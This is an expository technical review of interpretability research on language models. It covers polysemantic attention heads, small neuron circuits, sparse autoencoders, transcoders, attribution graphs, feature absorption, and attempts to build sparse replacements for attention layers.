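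In the clearest case, Luger and colleagues studied a head that performed induction on rhymes, matching sounds instead of tokens. An ordinary induction head completes repeated sequences. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head attends from the second A to B and makes B more likely to come next. In a poem, the rhyme head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its largest QK term paired a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. Its OV circuit copied the line break, making another one more likely. Other heads matched words with their translations, their opposites or related kinship terms.

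The second head, mentioned earlier, links line breaks, the two parts of a year and the pieces of a long word. A previous study had named it "line width" because it helped measure the width of a line. Its queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three uses, and few strong examples fell outside them. The name was therefore correct for only one of the head's uses.

Even the individual uses were hard to describe exactly. From the examples, the rule for years seemed to cover 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature analysis had shown this limit, and its cause is unknown. The apparent rule was wrong for only 13 of the 1,000 years, but those are recent years, which probably come up much more often than most of the others.

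An earlier study had reported that the third head selected the answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. The head also helped classify the sentiment of a text and follow a dialogue between two speakers, and its activations formed one continuous cloud rather than clusters. In each case, the head seemed to attend to content that the model had marked as relevant and to copy that content when the model was about to repeat it.

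Each case involved different features, and their directions were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. But the head's key weights mapped them to similar vectors, which suggests that the head treats them as versions of the same thing. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single, general function, but they aren't sure. They examined only a handful of examples, and they don't have a description precise enough to test on the rest.

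The fourth head mostly connected the names of places and people. Luger and colleagues noticed that it seemed to attend to whichever item did not belong. They tested this with 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20% expected by chance.

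The head's attention score increases with the similarity between the query from the country and the key from the city. The average cosine similarity was −0.47 for a country and its own cities and close to zero for cities elsewhere, so the head attends less to the country's own cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar (+0.17), so the head's weights turn a positive similarity into a negative one. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

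The rule worked much less well on ordinary text. Some of the head's examples weren't about places at all, and others mentioned only places from one region, so none was the odd one out. One puzzling example did follow the rule. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from the first word of "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the attention weight dropped from 0.87 to 0.08, while the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. A description based on words could not have predicted this, because the word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia. Even so, Luger and colleagues believe they have found only part of what the head does with places.

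In three of the four cases, the first plausible name was too narrow or covered only part of what the head did. These are problems in describing individual heads, and they can arise even if no feature is spread over several heads. Luger and colleagues would like to find an attention counterpart of the Hebrew feature, which would be hidden in the weak activity of many heads that each seem easy to interpret.

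### Small circuits made of neurons

If neurons are so hard to name, one would expect them to be poor building blocks for explanations. Arora and colleagues nevertheless found small circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. In their main task, the model has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, for example "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranking ones and set all the others to their average activations. If $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the correct and the incorrect verb, then the faithfulness score of a circuit $C$ is

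$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the value for the intact model, $m(C)$ is the value with only the circuit's neurons working normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the value with every neuron set to its average. A score of 1 means the circuit alone gives the correct verb as large an advantage as the whole model does. A second score, completeness, is the same fraction with only the circuit's neurons set to their averages. Ideally it is 0. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both. Circuits of autoencoder features are no smaller.

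Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because they used the wrong baseline. They treated the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output as its neurons, but this output is in the arbitrary basis of the residual stream. Using the activations of the actual neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better estimate of each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. The method replaces every nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input, so a single backward pass yields an estimate for every neuron.

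Polysemantic neurons can form a small circuit if the task requires only one of each neuron's uses. For example, a neuron that helps with plural subjects may also respond to Korean text, but this second use doesn't interfere because the test sentences contain no Korean. We therefore can't conclude from a circuit's small size that its neurons are monosemantic. 200 neurons is also a lot for distinguishing singular from plural, since a network with a separate neuron for every feature might need only a few.

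### Whether a useful unit needs a name

Arora and colleagues also applied their method to questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer and selected 23 whose automatically written descriptions were particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Changing a group's strength altered the top answer for every group except "state".

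One neuron in the "say a capital" group had the description "the word 'is' in connection with state capitals". By changing only this neuron's activation, Arora and colleagues could make the model name the state instead of the capital in most of their 50 questions. This is good evidence that a single neuron can play an understandable part in a computation. But this neuron was the most influential in its group, and the interpretation did not cover the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit. One neuron in the group that makes the model say "Austin" had the description "words ending in 'un'", which gives little idea of what it contributes to the circuit.

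Whether a unit needs a name depends on what the explanation is for. To change how the model answers a particular kind of question, it is enough to know which neurons affect the answer. A poorly described neuron can be as useful for this as a clearly named one, and many of the influential neurons in the Dallas circuit were poorly described. Conversely, Shi and colleagues point out that a network may not use a feature even if its description fits well. In their grading of the evidence, a claim about how the network computes something requires intervening on the network and measuring the effect.

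Predicting a model's behavior on new text takes more than a list of influential neurons. People also need a rule for when each neuron will be active and what it will do then, which usually means a description. Without names, a circuit also quickly becomes unreadable. When Arora and colleagues traced the connections between the 1,000 most influential neurons for verb agreement, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness score of 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret, and they hope to describe groups of neurons instead. This seems sensible if features are spread over shared neurons, since a group can have one clear effect even if each neuron in it has several uses.

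A description can also hold for only one task. "Selects the answer" describes the third HeadVis head well when the model is answering multiple-choice questions, but it is a mistake to assume that the name applies everywhere. Researchers who use such local names should state which inputs the names apply to, though they often know this only roughly.

### What reuse across tasks means

The answer-selection head raises another difficulty, because a unit can take part in many tasks while having only one function. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured such reuse in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they defined the circuit as the 10% of units with the largest estimated effect, once using whole attention heads and feed-forward layers as units and once using individual neurons.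 They then calculated the share of each circuit made up of units that appeared in the circuits for at least half of that task's examples.

For heads and whole layers, median reuse between examples was 88.6%, so the circuits for a task were fairly consistent. But they were hardly specific to that task, since removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points. Removing a task's own neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing another task's, but median reuse of neurons between examples was only 3.9%.

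The low figure for neurons is consistent with the small circuits reported by Arora and colleagues. The top 10% of neurons amounts to at least 23,000 per example, and most of these probably have small effects. In most tasks, removing the few that recur across examples did more harm than removing the same number of other neurons. A small set of recurring neurons may therefore account for much of the behaviour, while many others contribute only to particular examples.

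The sharing of heads and layers has simpler explanations than superposition. Most of the shared components were whole feed-forward layers, each containing thousands of neurons. Two tasks can use the same layer without sharing any neurons, and in these experiments, neuron circuits overlapped only for closely related tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, which Li and Subramani examined more closely, the few shared heads had general-purpose roles, much like the answer-selection head. Reuse suggests polysemanticity only if no single description covers all the uses. Low overlap between neuron circuits doesn't show that neurons are monosemantic either, because a neuron with ten unrelated uses might well be needed for only one of the six tasks.

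The choice of method also affects which units appear to be shared, so some of the apparent reuse may be a product of the method. Li and Subramani estimated each unit's effect in two ways, and the two resulting circuits of heads and layers for the same task had only 23% of their combined components in common. Circuits for different tasks overlapped far more, at 56%, when they all came from the method behind the figures above. With the other method, the difference between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's was larger, at 5.4 percentage points.

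Removing an unwanted behaviour by switching off the heads and layers in its circuit is likely to damage other abilities. Neurons allow a more selective change, but the ones that matter vary from example to example. In a preliminary test, Li and Subramani found that circuits built from learned features were not both consistent and specific either.

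## Sparse replacements for feed-forward layers

Since neurons are so hard to label, researchers have looked for other units to describe what a layer does. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations in terms of a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Bricken and colleagues developed the method for language models, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) did so independently in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

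### What a sparse autoencoder lists

The input is a single activation vector $x$ from the model, such as the residual stream at one token. The autoencoder computes an activation $z_i$ for each of its $F$ units, then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up the units' output vectors $d_i$:

$$z_i = \operatorname{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i\, d_i.$$

This has the form of a feed-forward layer, with an input vector $e_i$ and an output vector $d_i$ for each unit. In the version Templeton and colleagues used, training minimises the average of

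$$L = \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\, \|d_i\|.$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, training could reduce the activity penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the output vectors. TopK autoencoders, a later variant, don't need an activity penalty because they keep only the $k$ largest activations and set the rest to zero.

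Researchers usually call the units features, although it is disputed whether they match the model's own features. Templeton and colleagues learned as many as 34 million features, but fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. This turns a vector of numbers without obvious meaning into a fairly short list of features, which might include "Golden Gate Bridge".

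More powerful algorithms can find such lists, but they might recover features that the model itself cannot extract. Bricken and colleagues preferred the autoencoder partly because it processes a vector much as a feed-forward layer does.

The list shows which features are present, but not how the layer computed them. Suppose one autoencoder finds a feature with direction $w$ before a feed-forward layer, and another finds a feature after the layer that reads along $r$. If the neurons are ReLUs, a small increase in the earlier feature changes the reading of the later one at the rate

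$$\sum_{i\ \text{active}} (u_i \cdot w)(v_i \cdot r),$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the input and output vectors of neuron $i$, and the sum includes only the neurons active on the present text. If one neuron contributes 2 and another −1.5, the connection is 0.5 when both are active and −1.5 when only the other one is. The same two features can therefore have a positive connection in one sentence and a negative one in the next. With thousands of neurons involved, a connection measured on one text says little about the layer in general.

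### Imitating the layer from input to output

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem by changing what the network has to reproduce. Their transcoder has the same architecture as a sparse autoencoder, but it receives the input of a feed-forward layer and has to match the layer's output:

$$L = \|\mathrm{FF}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i, \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i.$$

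Others had suggested transcoders, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to explore them in detail. A transcoder can replace the feed-forward layer, so the analysis no longer includes the layer's original neurons.

Feature $i$ of a transcoder in an early layer adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream. Feature $j$ of a transcoder in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its own input vector $e_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ is therefore

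$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. If it is 0.5 and feature $i$ has an activation of 4, feature $j$ receives 2, and if feature $i$ is inactive, it receives nothing. (This leaves out normalisation and indirect effects through the layers in between.) If the earlier feature is at another position $s$, its contribution through attention head $h$ is

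$$A^h_{ts}\; z_i(s)\; \left(e_j^\top W^h_{OV}\, d_i\right),$$

which again has a fixed part and a part that depends on the text.

The fixed part lets researchers learn something about a feature without looking at any text. For example, the dot products of $e_i$ with the token embeddings show which tokens activate a feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

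Dunefsky and colleagues also tried to work out what features in a later layer respond to without seeing the text that activated them. One feature received input from features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the texts that activated it most strongly confirmed this. The result is more convincing than a description written from those texts, because they could not have suggested the guess. However, the researchers carried out only nine such studies.

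### Are transcoder features easier to interpret?

Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, a difference too small to mean much.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports a larger gap in automated scores. A language model judged from a feature's description which text activates the feature, and guessing would be right half the time. Paulo and colleagues also measured how much the original model's loss increased when they inserted each replacement. Besides plain transcoders, they tested skip transcoders, which add a linear term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the output.

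| Model and active units | Measure | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, 32 | Correct judgements | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| | Increase in loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M, 64 | Correct judgements | 67.2% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| | Increase in loss | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 32 | Correct judgements | 75.8% | – | 79.6% |
| | Increase in loss | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

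The plain transcoders were easier to interpret than the autoencoders but did more damage to the model. The greater damage is expected, because an autoencoder receives the vector it has to rebuild, while a transcoder has to compute the layer's output from its input. Only the skip transcoders did better than the autoencoders on both measures. However, their linear term is a dense matrix that Paulo and colleagues did not try to interpret, so part of the improvement comes from a component without named features.

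### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

With a separate transcoder for each layer, a path through the model can pass through many near-copies of one feature. When the model had to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Their cross-layer transcoder shortens such paths. Each feature reads the stream at one layer but can write to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones:

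$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $\hat y^\ell$ is the estimated output of feed-forward layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}$ contains their output vectors for layer $\ell$.

In an 18-layer research model, a transcoder with 10 million features had an average reconstruction error of 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token. These errors build up when the transcoder replaces every feed-forward layer at once. With all of its feed-forward layers replaced, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test was hard because it used only prompts on which the original model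 was right but less than 80% confident.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a "local replacement model" to explain the model's behaviour on an individual prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and add each layer's reconstruction error back in as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values. The output then matches the original exactly, and the input to every feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges, and can have millions of them even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove the less influential parts, which typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have since implemented the method for open models such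 as Gemma-2-2B.

The most serious omission is how the attention patterns are computed, because the graphs treat them as frozen. In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally", but not to the "Aunt" before it, which caused the head to attend there. In another, the model picks answer B, 1945, to a question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph links the choice to the letter B in the list of answers, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step is in the attention patterns. The graphs include what the OV circuits move but leave out the QK circuits. Researchers hope to fill this gap with sparse replacements for attention layers.

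Even apart from attention, the local replacement's exact match with the original model's output shows little about whether the two share a mechanism, because the added errors guarantee the match. Ameisen and colleagues tested the mechanism by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of removing the first. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the models diverged increasingly in later layers. The graphs are a good source of hypotheses, but each one needs its own test.

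Shorter paths can also be misleading. Suppose one layer computes "A and B", and a later layer combines the result with C. If A, B and C are all available early on, a cross-layer feature could detect the whole combination at once and write the answer directly to the later layer. This would require one active feature instead of two, but the graph would no longer show the intermediate step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of failure in a toy model with known logic, where a sum of short circuits replaces a deeper one, and shows that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. There is preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in language models.

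### What the reconstruction leaves out

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activations could predict about half of an autoencoder's error vector and over 90% of its length. Larger autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same passages as smaller ones. Autoencoders therefore seem to miss something systematically, so their error shouldn't be ignored as random noise. Making them larger may not be enough to recover what they miss.

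Squared error can be a poor measure of how much an autoencoder's errors harm the model's predictions. In experiments on GPT-4, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that, with 128 active units and the same squared error, TopK autoencoders harmed predictions less than other types did. This also means that a small error could contain something important.

Attribution graphs include the errors as nodes, which at least shows where an explanation is incomplete. This works well if a path runs mostly through named features. But when Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in garbled spelling, nearly all the nodes for the garbled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace how the model identified the request as one to refuse.

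### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary of learned features grows, broad features tend to split into narrower ones. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096, they found three. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third responded to strings that decode to readable text, a pattern the researchers did not see at first.

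Bricken and colleagues suggested that a small dictionary may be a summary of a larger one, in which case finding the "correct" size would matter less. This is reasonable if the larger dictionary's features are easy to group back together. But when Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all of them. They often had to group similar features by hand, which is slow and probably loses information.

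Feature absorption is worse, because it makes a feature's name wrong in unpredictable cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trace it to the sparsity penalty. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $q$ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The token "short" has both properties, so its activation vector is $p + q$. An autoencoder can represent this in two ways:

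| Solution | Active units on "short" | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| A unit for each property | 2 | $1 + 1 = 2$ |
| One unit with direction $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ |

Both reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the merged unit has a lower penalty. Training therefore turns the "starts with S" unit off on "short" but keeps it active on other words that start with S.

Chanin and colleagues found this case in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. A feature that seemed to detect words starting with S was inactive on "short", and a feature for the word "short" was active instead. Removing the "short" feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but not if they had already removed the "starts with S" direction from that feature. The model was still using the "starts with S" information, which the autoencoder had merged into the "short" feature.

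Absorption occurred in all of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Paulo and colleagues found similar rates in transcoders, although the results were noisy. Their transcoders and autoencoders had the same limit on the number of active units, so both could benefit from merging properties. Researchers have proposed "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of detail, as a possible remedy. Until such a remedy works reliably, an inactive "deception" feature is weak evidence that a model isn't representing deception.

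### No single correct dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) investigated whether any dictionary is the right one, with a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the feature added something the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary for GPT-2 small, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768 features. One of these, for the phrase "make sure", was entirely absent from the smaller dictionary.

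A larger dictionary is more complete, but its features may be combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the output vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This second autoencoder approximated each vector as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 units. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into units for science, famous people, German, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the output vectors, so the Einstein feature may represent something that its parts don't capture.

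These findings rule out a strong claim about autoencoders, but autoencoders can still be useful. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. Learned features are also somewhat stable across models. Bricken and colleagues compared two separately trained transformers and found that a typical feature in one had a counterpart in the other, with a correlation of 0.72 between their activations. For neurons, the correlation was 0.46. The features are therefore not arbitrary, although a dictionary of them is one of many possible descriptions.

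### Comparison with random directions

Most evaluations assume that an autoencoder that scores well has found the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested this assumption on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 directions were active at once, and each autoencoder had the correct number of units and the correct sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions, and one of these matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as features are in real text, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

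The true features in real language models' activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones. One restricted version kept its output vectors fixed at random values during training, and another did the same with its input vectors. In a "soft-frozen" version, the output vectors could move only while their cosine similarity with their random starting values stayed at 0.8 or above.

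The soft-frozen version came close to the fully trained autoencoder on every test. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%, and its descriptions were almost as accurate (0.87 and 0.90). It also did almost as well when a single unit had to detect a concept such as sentiment (0.69 and 0.72), and about as well when researchers edited facts by changing units (0.73 and 0.72).

But the soft-frozen vectors can still move far from their random starting points. A vector that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional stream of Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this leaves plenty of room for learning. The versions with fully frozen vectors did clearly worse, explaining only 58% and 60% of the variance and scoring around 0.6 on editing. Even the version with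 frozen output vectors could learn when each unit should be active, which is largely what a description captures.

The experiment therefore shows that the usual scores hardly distinguish a well-placed direction from a roughly placed one. It doesn't show that autoencoders learn nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues describe it as a criticism of the evaluations rather than of the method. They did not test transcoders.

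Bricken and colleagues had tried a different control, randomising the language model instead of the autoencoder. When they shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer, an autoencoder still found many features for single tokens, but the researchers could not interpret most of the others. Some of what makes features interpretable therefore comes from the text, but the richer features seem to depend on what the model has learned.

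### Interpretable features as evidence for superposition

Sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even in models without superposition, so their success does not confirm the superposition hypothesis. In an example adapted from Leask and colleagues, a model represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own perpendicular direction in a six-dimensional space, so there is no superposition. An autoencoder with nine units can still learn one unit for each combination, such as "blue square", because it then needs only one active unit per input instead of two. All nine units would be easy to name, and there would be more of them than dimensions.

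Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data show that a TopK autoencoder can recover features in superposition under favourable conditions, which included the right number of units and the right sparsity. Nobody knows the right values for a language model.

Transcoders provide somewhat more relevant evidence. Under the stronger form of the hypothesis, a layer approximates a much larger network in which few neurons are active at a time, and a transcoder is a network of this kind. The hypothesis would be doubtful if no such network could imitate the layer, so the fairly low errors support it. The support is slight, because a network with millions of units could also imitate an ordinary layer by learning a separate response to each of many situations. More direct tests would apply both methods to a model whose neurons are already known to be interpretable, or compare them with methods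 that split the model's weights instead of its activations.

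## Sparse replacements for attention layers

A transcoder has the same form as the feed-forward layer it imitates, but it is wider and has fewer units active at a time. The counterpart for attention would be a layer with thousands of heads, few of them active at once, each doing one job. As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues did not know how to build such a layer, and most existing methods achieve less than this.

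### Why the transcoder recipe does not carry over

A transcoder processes each token separately, but an attention head's output depends on every earlier position. A full replacement for an attention layer therefore has to be trained on whole passages, and a description of one of the replacement's units has to cover both what the information is and which positions it comes from.

A head can write along up to $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ directions, whereas a neuron writes along only one. A head's attention score, $x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s$, depends jointly on two positions. It is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed.

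The score is a sum of up to $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ terms, but it is hard to replace a head with one small head per term because the softmax exponentiates the total. Suppose a head looks for a position that matches both a first name and a surname, and each match adds 3 to the score. Before normalisation, a position with both matches gets a weight of $e^6 \approx 403$ and a position with one match gets $e^3 \approx 20$, a ratio of 20. If one small head looks for first names and another for surnames, their combined weights for the same positions are about 40 and 21, a ratio of only 2. The two small heads therefore respond to either match, while the original head responds strongly only when both are present. Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of such one-dimensional heads can't approximate every real head.

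### Autoencoders on attention outputs

The simplest approach leaves the attention patterns alone and decomposes only the layer's output. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, took the outputs of all heads in a layer, before the final linear map, and joined them end to end into one long vector. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these vectors. Each feature's output vector $d_i$ consists of one slice $d_i^h$ per head, so a feature can extend across heads, and head $h$ has a share of

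$$\frac{\|d_i^h\|}{\sum_{j} \|d_i^j\|}.$$

A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors $v_s^h$ from earlier positions, so a feature's activation also splits up by head and position:

$$z_i(t) = \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(b_i + \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{ts}\,(e_i^h \cdot v_s^h)\Big).$$

The autoencoder learns the slices $e_i^h$ and $d_i^h$ but takes the attention weights $A^h_{ts}$ from the original model. It can therefore show which tokens contributed to a feature, but not why the heads attended to them.

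In GPT-2 small, the autoencoders had between 3 and 21 features active per token, depending on the layer. Kissane and colleagues could interpret about 80% of a random sample of features. Replacing a layer's output with its reconstruction avoided 76% to 99% of the increase in loss that deleting the output would cause. These percentages make the reconstructions sound better than they are, since a reconstruction that avoids 80% of the increase still causes a fifth of it.

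Many of the features perform induction for one particular token. For example, one is active on the second "black" in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard, and makes "board" more likely. Others track the topic of the whole text or the immediate context, such as whether the token is inside a question.

Kissane and colleagues used the features to examine all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. For each head, they looked at the ten features in which it had the largest share. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs. Ten features per head is a small sample, and judging which features are closely related is subjective. But they confirmed one case without the autoencoder. Removing one head in layer 10 hurt the model more than removing any other head in that layer, both at copying digits and at completing web addresses.

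The features also helped distinguish two induction heads that had seemed redundant. One head's features suggested that it needs at least two matching tokens before it copies the next one. When Kissane and colleagues changed real examples so that only one token still matched, this head's average attention to the token it would have copied fell from 0.55 to 0.05. The other head's average was still 0.43.

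In a third case, the text introduces John and Mary, mentions John again as the one giving away some milk, and stops just before the recipient's name, "Mary", which the model has to predict. Earlier work had found that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but had not identified what the signal was. Three features suggested that it records whether the name came before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of two attention layers at the repeated name with outputs from altered sentences. Outputs from sentences with new names and extra filler text preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name, as long as the name's position relative to "and" stayed the same. When the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside", the outputs preserved 43%. In all three cases, researchers used the features to form a hypothesis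 and tested it with an independent experiment, which is probably the best way to use them.

Many features in large autoencoders of this kind never become active. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, trace this to attention outputs varying little along many dimensions. They measured effective rank, which counts dimensions but gives less weight to those along which the activations vary little. It was about 60% of the full number of dimensions for attention outputs, compared with about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. An autoencoder's features normally start in random directions, many of which point mostly where attention outputs hardly vary. In an autoencoder with a million features for Llama-3.1-8B, starting the features in the subspace where the outputs vary most and using a different optimiser reduced the inactive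 share from 87% to below 1%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that head superposition lowers the rank by making the heads' outputs overlap. But the outputs of heads with related jobs would also overlap. If anything, the low rank suggests that attention layers have more dimensions than they need for their outputs, although they might still have too few heads.

### The attention replacement layer

In Anthropic's first attempt, Jermyn and colleagues trained a layer with many heads to reproduce the output of an original attention layer, with each new head meant to be one attentional feature. The new layer uses only the original's inputs and outputs, so it could in principle be used to explain the attention patterns as well as the outputs.

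To keep the heads simple, they favoured a penalty of the form

$$\sum_h \left[\,\|W^h_{QK}\|_*\; \|W^h_{OV}\|_*\right]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1,$$

where $\|W\|_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values (a measure of both how many directions the matrix uses and how strongly). Two simple cases show why $\beta$ has to be in this range. Let every direction have a singular value of 1.

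- *Two unrelated skip-trigrams.* Each needs one QK direction and one OV direction. In a single head, both norms are 2 and the penalty is $4^\beta$. In separate heads, the total penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$. Separating them is cheaper if $\beta > \tfrac12$.
- *An induction head* that matches along $N$ directions and copies along $M$. As one head, it costs $(NM)^\beta$. One-dimensional heads would have to cover every combination of a match and a copied direction, at a cost of $NM$. Keeping the head whole is cheaper if $\beta < 1$.

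The penalty therefore separates unrelated jobs but keeps a complex one together. Jermyn and colleagues found replacement heads for particular skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction. But the results were always somewhat messy, training was hard to scale to many heads, and they had no clear measure for choosing among the many possible settings. They dropped the approach in favor of simpler experiments, though they still thought it could probably be made to work.

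### Multi-token transcoders

The next method learns what information to move but borrows the attention patterns. A multi-token transcoder first computes feature activations $a_i(s)$ at each position, as an autoencoder does. Each feature then moves to later positions through its own mixture of the original heads' patterns:

$$z_i(t) = \sum_{s \le t}\Big(\sum_h c_i^h A^h_{ts}\Big)\, a_i(s), \qquad \hat y_t = c + \sum_i z_i(t)\, d_i.$$

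The numbers $c_i^h$, called head loadings, are the same for every text. One extra pattern keeps information at its own position, so the transcoder can also imitate processing that doesn't involve other tokens. Unlike an attention-output autoencoder, the transcoder shows both where a feature starts and where it ends.

Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to whatever was surprising, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another tracked negative sentiment that the text was about to reverse, and its output changed sign at the reversal. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction, and several often had almost identical head loadings. A common but unexplained type attended positively to the current token and negatively to the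 one before.

A second version tested for head superposition by limiting each feature to one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features (L0) to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse, and more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated.

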